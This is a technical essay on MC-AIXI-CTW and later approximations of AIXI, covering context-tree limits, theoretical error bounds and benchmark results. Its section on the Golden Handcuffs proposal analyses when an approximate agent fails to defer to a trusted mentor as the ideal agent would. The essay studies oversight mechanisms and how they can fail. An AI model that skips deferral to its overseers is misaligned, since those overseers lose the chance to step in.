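Suppose that actions and percepts are one bit each, the agent acts at random, and every percept is the XOR of the last ten bits of the history (1 if an odd number of them are ones). A program for this rule takes a line or two. A tree has to check all ten bits, because given only nine of them, the percept is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The smallest correct tree is therefore the full tree of depth 10, with 1,023 splits and 1,024 leaves. If D is greater than 10, the tree's code is 2,047 bits long.

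The algorithm also has to estimate each leaf's probability from that leaf's share of the data. The correct tree gains at most one bit per cycle on a tree that ignores the history, so it takes about 3,800 cycles to overtake that tree. The universal mixture needs roughly as many cycles as the program has bits. If the rule uses the last 20 bits, the program barely changes, but the correct tree's code grows to 2,097,151 bits and it takes nearly four million cycles to overtake the tree that ignores the history.

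FAC-CTW is computable, so the universal mixture includes it. For any string of percepts, the universal mixture therefore needs at most a fixed number of bits more than FAC-CTW. That number is the length of the shortest program for FAC-CTW.

A larger D does not remove the difference, since it only adds trees with a longer finite memory. For example, an environment could output the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), whatever the agent does. A short program can predict every bit, but a tree of any fixed depth D eventually gives every new bit a probability of about 1/2, because in the long run 0 and 1 follow any given run of D bits equally often. More simulations don't help either, because they only improve the planning done with this model.

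Spending more computation on MC-AIXI-CTW does not turn it into AIXI. Veness and colleagues point out that an average of two mixtures is also a mixture, so a designer can add other classes of models. The designer still has to choose those classes and find a fast way to compute with them.

### The dispute over practical approximation

In their abstract, Veness and colleagues write that it was previously unclear whether AIXI's theory could motivate practical algorithms, and that they answer this open question "in the affirmative". In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) write that whether "a good practical approximation of AIXI can be constructed remains an open problem". Ng is an author of both papers.

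The two statements can be reconciled, because the earlier one is about whether the theory can lead to a working agent, which MC-AIXI-CTW is, while the later one depends on what "good" means. Yang-Zhao and colleagues call MC-AIXI-CTW the most direct approximation so far, but note that it is restricted to n-Markov environments, and they built Φ-AIXI-CTW to overcome that restriction.

More recently, Genewein and colleagues wrote that deriving practical algorithms that scale "remains elusive", though they count MC-AIXI-CTW as some progress. The proofs are consistent with this more modest description. They show that FAC-CTW learns a limited class of environments efficiently, but even within that class, a simple rule such as XOR can require a very large context tree.

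### Errors about actions the agent does not take

Theorem 2 assumes that the agent estimates the value of the same policy that produced the history. The theorem therefore does not bound the agent's errors about actions it never tries.

Such errors can make AIXI itself fail under a bad prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from that policy. The prior gives a large weight to an environment that looks normal until the agent deviates from the policy and gives no reward from then on. The agent never deviates, so it never sees evidence against this belief. They name ergodic MDPs as an exception, but only if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit, a condition MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't meet because its horizon is fixed.

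Suwandi bounds this kind of error for a learned model that approximates an ideal Bayesian mixture on episodes of fixed length. The training error η is the KL divergence between the two, in bits per episode, when some behaviour policy chooses the actions. FAC-CTW could be the learned model, although calculating its η against a universal mixture would require the mixture itself.

A branch is a history together with the next action. Call it poorly covered if the policy under evaluation reaches it more than c times as often as the behaviour policy did. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error in the policy's value is at most

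δ + √(½ ln 2 · c · η)

where δ is the probability of entering a poorly covered branch during an episode. If η is 0.001, c is 10 and δ is 0.05, the bound is about 0.11. Reducing η to zero brings it down to 0.05 and no further. Suwandi shows by example that both terms are necessary. The value of δ also depends on which policy the planner picks, and a planner tends to pick branches about which its model is too optimistic.

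Suppose an environment has a prior weight of 1/100, and the behaviour policy takes a certain action in one episode out of 100. Only one training episode in 10,000 combines the two, so even a bad prediction there adds very little to η. But an agent that is in that environment and always takes that action gets the bad prediction in every episode.

Suwandi proves that this can happen inside a single universal mixture. For infinitely many computable environments, some approximate model has an excess prediction error on the order of κ · η · 2^K(μ), where κ is the policy's highest ratio of use to coverage. Each additional bit in the environment's description doubles the possible error. These are worst cases, and the factor 2^K(μ) arises only if the history already identifies the agent's environment. If the history does not yet distinguish the environments, the worst-case error is on the order of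 κ · η.

### What this means for deferring to a mentor

Some proposals for safe agents have proofs that apply only to an ideal Bayesian agent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a pessimistic variant of AIXI that hands control to a trusted mentor when the best value it can expect falls below a threshold. The agent considers very low rewards possible, down to −L, although it never receives rewards that low. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids novel situations in which it cannot rule out a low one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does nearly as well as the best mentor while calling on mentors less and less often, and that it avoids certain bad events. They leave computable approximations to future work.

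An implementation has to estimate the value that determines when it defers to the mentor. Suwandi shows that the approximate agent is certain to make the same decision as the ideal one only if the ideal value is further from the threshold than (L + 1)b + ζ, where b is the previous calculation's bound on the value error, taken over all the policies the agent considers, and ζ is the planner's own error. If L is 9, b is 0.05 and planning is exact, the margin is 0.5 on a scale from −9 to 1. A designer can raise the threshold by (L + 1)b so that the agent never misses a deferral the ideal agent would make, but it will then defer more often than necessary.

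The error margin widens in unusual situations, where a mentor would be most useful. After a history that had probability p in training, the error for the rest of the episode can be as large as η/p. If η and p are both 0.001, that is one bit, and the value bound is 0.59 of the range of returns, even if the agent continues to act exactly as it did in training.

Agreement about when to defer is also not enough. In another of Suwandi's examples, there are two equally likely environments, and action 0 succeeds only in the first while action 1 succeeds only in the second. Both actions therefore have an expected value of 1/2, and the ideal agent breaks the tie by taking action 0. The approximate model gives action 1 a very slightly higher value, so the approximate agent takes action 1. With a threshold of 0, neither agent defers. In the first environment, the ideal agent never fails and the approximate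 agent always does, however small the training error. In the second environment, the reverse is true. Suwandi does not present this as a counterexample to Golden Handcuffs under its own assumptions. An approximate version would need a separate guarantee for the actions the agent takes when the mentor is not in control.

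## What the experiments found

In tests by Veness and colleagues, MC-AIXI-CTW came close to optimal play in Tiger and seven other small problems, though some of them took a great deal of experience or computing time. The theorems did not guarantee this, because they allow errors so large that the agent might never have learned to play Tiger sensibly.

### Eight small problems

In most of the problems, the agent cannot observe the full state. In the one-dimensional maze and the 4×4 grid, every observation is the same, so the agent can infer its position only from its moves and rewards. In the cheese maze, it sees the walls around it, but several cells look alike. Extended Tiger adds a chair to the Tiger problem. The agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up before opening a door. The other problems are games: tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, Kuhn poker (a two-player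 game with three cards) against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy, and biased rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise chooses at random.

Each test began with a learning phase in which the agent explored. At various points Veness and colleagues switched exploration off and recorded the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows what the agent needed to play near-optimally on an eight-core workstation. Memory is the context depth D divided by the number of bits in a cycle.

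| Problem | Bits per cycle | Memory in cycles | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 3 | 10.7 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 11 | 8.7 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 11 | 8.7 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | 13 | 7.4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 24 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 2.6 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
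| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 6 | 5.3 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | 8 | 5.3 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

Tiger was slow mainly because of the search, which used fifty times as many simulations per decision as the agent had used while learning. At 10.6 seconds per decision, one evaluation of 5,000 cycles takes almost 15 hours. In Kuhn poker the agent decided in a tenth of a second but needed five million cycles of experience. Noisy rewards are a likely reason. The agent wins or loses at least one chip every round, but the best possible average is only 1/18 of a chip per round, so it takes many rounds to tell a good action from a slightly worse one.

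Veness and colleagues compared their agent with two other methods that learn from histories. U-Tree (1996) sorts histories into states with a tree, and splits a state when a statistical test suggests that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ (2010) predicts with a tree based on Lempel-Ziv compression, and is provably optimal in the long run if the environment is n-Markov. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every problem. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it has no result for tic-tac-toe because it would have had to go through every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its splitting tests took so long that some of its longer runs are missing.

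The U-Tree comparison depends on the authors' own implementation, because no public one existed. They had to settle many details themselves, including a limit of five steps on how much history U-Tree could use. In the 4×4 grid, MC-AIXI-CTW could use about 24 steps. They did tune U-Tree's exploration and learning rates for each problem, and they checked that their implementation of Active-LZ reproduced its published results.

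The tests give only weak support for using a separate tree for each percept bit. FAC-CTW did no worse than a single action-conditional tree had done in earlier tests, and it did slightly better on some problems.

### Pacman

The largest test was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states. The agent moves through a 17×17 maze without seeing its layout. It observes the walls next to it, the directions in which it can see food or a ghost, whether it can smell food within four cells, and whether a power pill is active. It loses 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 if a ghost catches it. It gains 10 for each piece of food and 100 for clearing the maze.

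The agent's average reward in Pac-Man rose with both experience and the number of simulations. Veness and colleagues watched it play and found that it had learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

The agent's trouble in corridors is consistent with its short context and planning horizon. A context depth of 96 bits covers about 24 cycles in the 4×4 grid but fewer than four in Pacman, where each cycle takes 26 bits, and the agent planned only four cycles ahead. If it has observed nothing useful in the last few moves and predicts nothing useful in the next few, it has little basis for choosing a direction. Its failure to chase ghosts may reflect the reward scheme rather than a failure to learn, since the published list of rewards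 includes none for eating a ghost.

Nobody knows the optimal policy for this version of Pacman, and the paper gives no scores for U-Tree or Active-LZ on it. The results therefore show only that the agent kept improving and learned sensible behaviors, which is weaker evidence than the small problems provide.

### How much the search contributed

To separate the model's contribution to good play from the search's, Veness and colleagues kept FAC-CTW and replaced ρUCT with a simpler planner. For each possible first action, this planner simulates futures in which all later actions are random, and it picks the first action with the best average reward. Both planners had the same horizon and number of simulations.

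| Problem | Reward per cycle with ρUCT | With one-step rollouts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 | 4.94 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| One-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

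The two planners scored almost the same on six of the eight problems. The gap in Tiger is too small to be meaningful, because finding the tiger instead of the gold once in 5,000 cycles changes the average by 0.022. Both Tiger scores are slightly above 1.08, the highest expected average for any policy, so the agent was a little lucky.

In Extended Tiger, the simpler planner earned about what an agent would get by listening forever, probably because standing up scores poorly if the next action is random. Each door then has a one in four chance of being opened, so the two doors together add (30 − 100)/4 = −17.5 points to the expected reward, whatever the agent has heard. ρUCT avoids this because it also searches for the best action after standing up.

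Rock-paper-scissors has a similar problem. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent beats it with rock, and then to play paper, because the opponent is certain to repeat rock. Scissors breaks even on average, and the certain win comes in one cycle out of four, so the average reward is 0.25 per cycle, which ρUCT achieved. A planner that models its later moves as random assigns no extra value to scissors, because random play against a certain rock also breaks even.

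The learned model therefore accounts for most of the agent's success on these problems. Veness and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, which they attribute to their "modest set of test domains", where planning several steps ahead matters less than an accurate model. They also found that CTW could improve the search. In a preliminary experiment on the cheese maze, they trained a CTW model to predict which actions ρUCT would choose, then used its predictions instead of random actions in the simulations. This clearly improved the agent's performance, and they got similar results on the other problems they tried.

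### Predicting rewards without an environment model

An agent can also use CTW without search. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI-CTW, which uses CTW to predict the total reward over the next few cycles after each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and sometimes explores at random. The agent learns the true total only several cycles later, so with a horizon of four cycles it keeps four CTW models, each of which learns from every fourth action.

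Kim and Lee compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the original problems, with eight random seeds each. AIQI-CTW did better on all three for the computing time allowed. However, MC-AIXI-CTW had much less search or experience than it had needed for near-optimal play in the original tests.

| Problem | Cycles in the 2026 test | Cycles for near-optimal play | Simulations in the 2026 test | Simulations for near-optimal play |
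|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 200 | 250 |
| 4×4 grid | 10,000 | 25,000 | 40 | 500 |

AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 cycles. Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW shorter runs to keep them manageable, and they say it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The exploration settings also matter, because with the values they list for rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW would still have been choosing about 95% of its actions at random when its learning period ended.

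The comparison is good evidence that AIQI-CTW gets more reward per second on small problems when computing time is short. The two programs share a code base, so the difference in speed is unlikely to come from how they were coded. But the experiment can't show which agent learns more from the same number of cycles, or which would play better with enough time and experience.

Giving up the environment model also has a theoretical drawback. AIQI-CTW learns how much reward followed an action under the policy the agent was using. In an example from Kim and Lee, one action yields the most reward if the agent repeats it throughout an episode, but an earlier policy usually stopped repeating it halfway. After learning from that policy's history, the agent avoids the action. An agent with an accurate environment model could calculate the reward for repeating the action, even if it had rarely done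 so.

### Larger classes of models

Other researchers kept the environment model and tried to widen the class of environments it can represent. Yang-Zhao and colleagues list several extensions that Veness, Bellemare and others made to the CTW mixture: context tree switching (2012), partition tree weighting and recursively factored environments (both 2013), and skip context tree switching (2014).

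Where an ordinary context tree checks the next older bit at each level, the tree in their own agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, checks a logical predicate, which is a yes-or-no question that can refer to any part of the history. Veness and colleagues had already suggested this and pointed out that the fast computation would still work.

The main test was a simulated epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections, taken from email data. The agent sees each person's test result, which can be positive, negative or missing. At each step it can do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the network, or quarantine between a fifth and all of it, starting with the most central people. Positive tests, vaccinations and quarantines all reduce the reward, and ending the epidemic brings a bonus of 2 points per person. A context of 96 raw bits would be of little use here because a single observation takes at least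 1,796 bits to encode, so the context would cover about a twentieth of it.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues generated 1,489 predicates, for example about the infection rate in parts of the network or how often the agent had recently chosen each action. That was too many for the tree, so they developed a method to select the useful ones. The method draws eight predicates at random, builds a decision diagram that shows when each reward is likely, and simplifies the diagram to find which of the eight are still needed. After 500 draws, it keeps the predicates that were still needed nearly every time they were drawn.

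Using these predicates, the agent learned to end the epidemic. It imposed quarantines almost all the time when the vaccine was weak, but mostly vaccinated when the vaccine was strong, using quarantine only at certain moments. U-Tree and a second tree-based method, PARSS, could choose from the same 1,489 predicates, but neither improved during training. On four simpler problems, Φ-AIXI-CTW performed as well as or better than both methods.

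The choice of predicates was critical. When a random forest, a standard machine learning method, picked thirty predicates instead, the agent's reward fell during training and its actions followed no clear pattern. Even with the better selection, the agent kept vaccinating people who had received two doses, although further doses had no effect. Most of the selected predicates described the current infection rate, so the agent could not tell how often it had vaccinated someone. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expect that predicates that encode more knowledge of the problem would fix this.

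Φ-AIXI-CTW handled an environment far beyond the original agent's abilities, but it relied on people to supply suitable questions about epidemics. The experiment did not include MC-AIXI-CTW, so it doesn't measure how much the predicates improved on raw bits.

### Neural networks trained to imitate the mixture

A neural network might learn useful features of the history from data. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues compared networks directly with CTW. They generated random prediction suffix trees, produced a 256-bit string from each, and trained networks to predict the next bit. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network has to infer the tree behind each new string from the string itself.

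On 6,000 new strings, the largest transformer (the type of network behind large language models) matched a CTW predictor with a maximum depth of 24. The largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, came close. No predictor can beat CTW on average here, because CTW computes the exact Bayesian mixture for the trees that generated the data. The experiment shows that a network can learn to imitate that calculation on strings no longer than those used in training.

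On strings of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) think the transformers probably failed because of how they encode positions, since the later positions never occurred in training. CTW works equally well at any length.

Networks have the advantage that their training data doesn't have to come from trees. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random programs, which they stopped after 1,000 steps. This amounts to sampling from a time-limited version of the universal mixture. Larger networks predicted these outputs better, but the exact mixture is incomputable, so the researchers could compare the results only with a loose bound.

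Networks can also learn relations between contexts, which CTW ignores because each leaf of its tree learns only from its own data. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested transformers on sources where one context carries information about another. In one, each symbol stood for a pair of independent parts, and the predictor had to learn which symbol stood for which pair. After 1,024 symbols, a Bayesian predictor that treated the contexts separately lost 0.124 bits per symbol compared with one that knew the source exactly. The best possible predictor without that knowledge lost 0.038, and transformers with eight layers lost 0.040. Feder and Urbanke did not test CTW itself.

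They also found that a network has a restricted model class of its own, which depends on its training data. They relabelled the symbols of a different source in a way the training had not included. The transformer lost 2.31 bits per symbol, close to the 2.24 that the ideal predictor for the training data should lose however long it observes the source.

Pure prediction has the same weakness in rare environments that Suwandi found in agents. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) prove that if a network's average excess loss is η, its extra error in an environment with prior weight w can be on the order of η/w. With a maximum depth of 24, the full tree of depth 4 has a prior weight of 2⁻³¹, or about one in two billion. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million strings, so if their trees followed CTW's standard prior, this one probably never appeared. CTW's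 extra loss on this tree would be at most 31 bits, plus the usual loss from learning its 16 leaf probabilities.

The networks compared with CTW predicted strings but did not choose actions. In MC-AIXI-CTW, a network would also have to process much longer histories or discard most of the past. The agent needed 25,000 cycles for Tiger, or 275,000 bits, which is more than a thousand times the length of the training strings.
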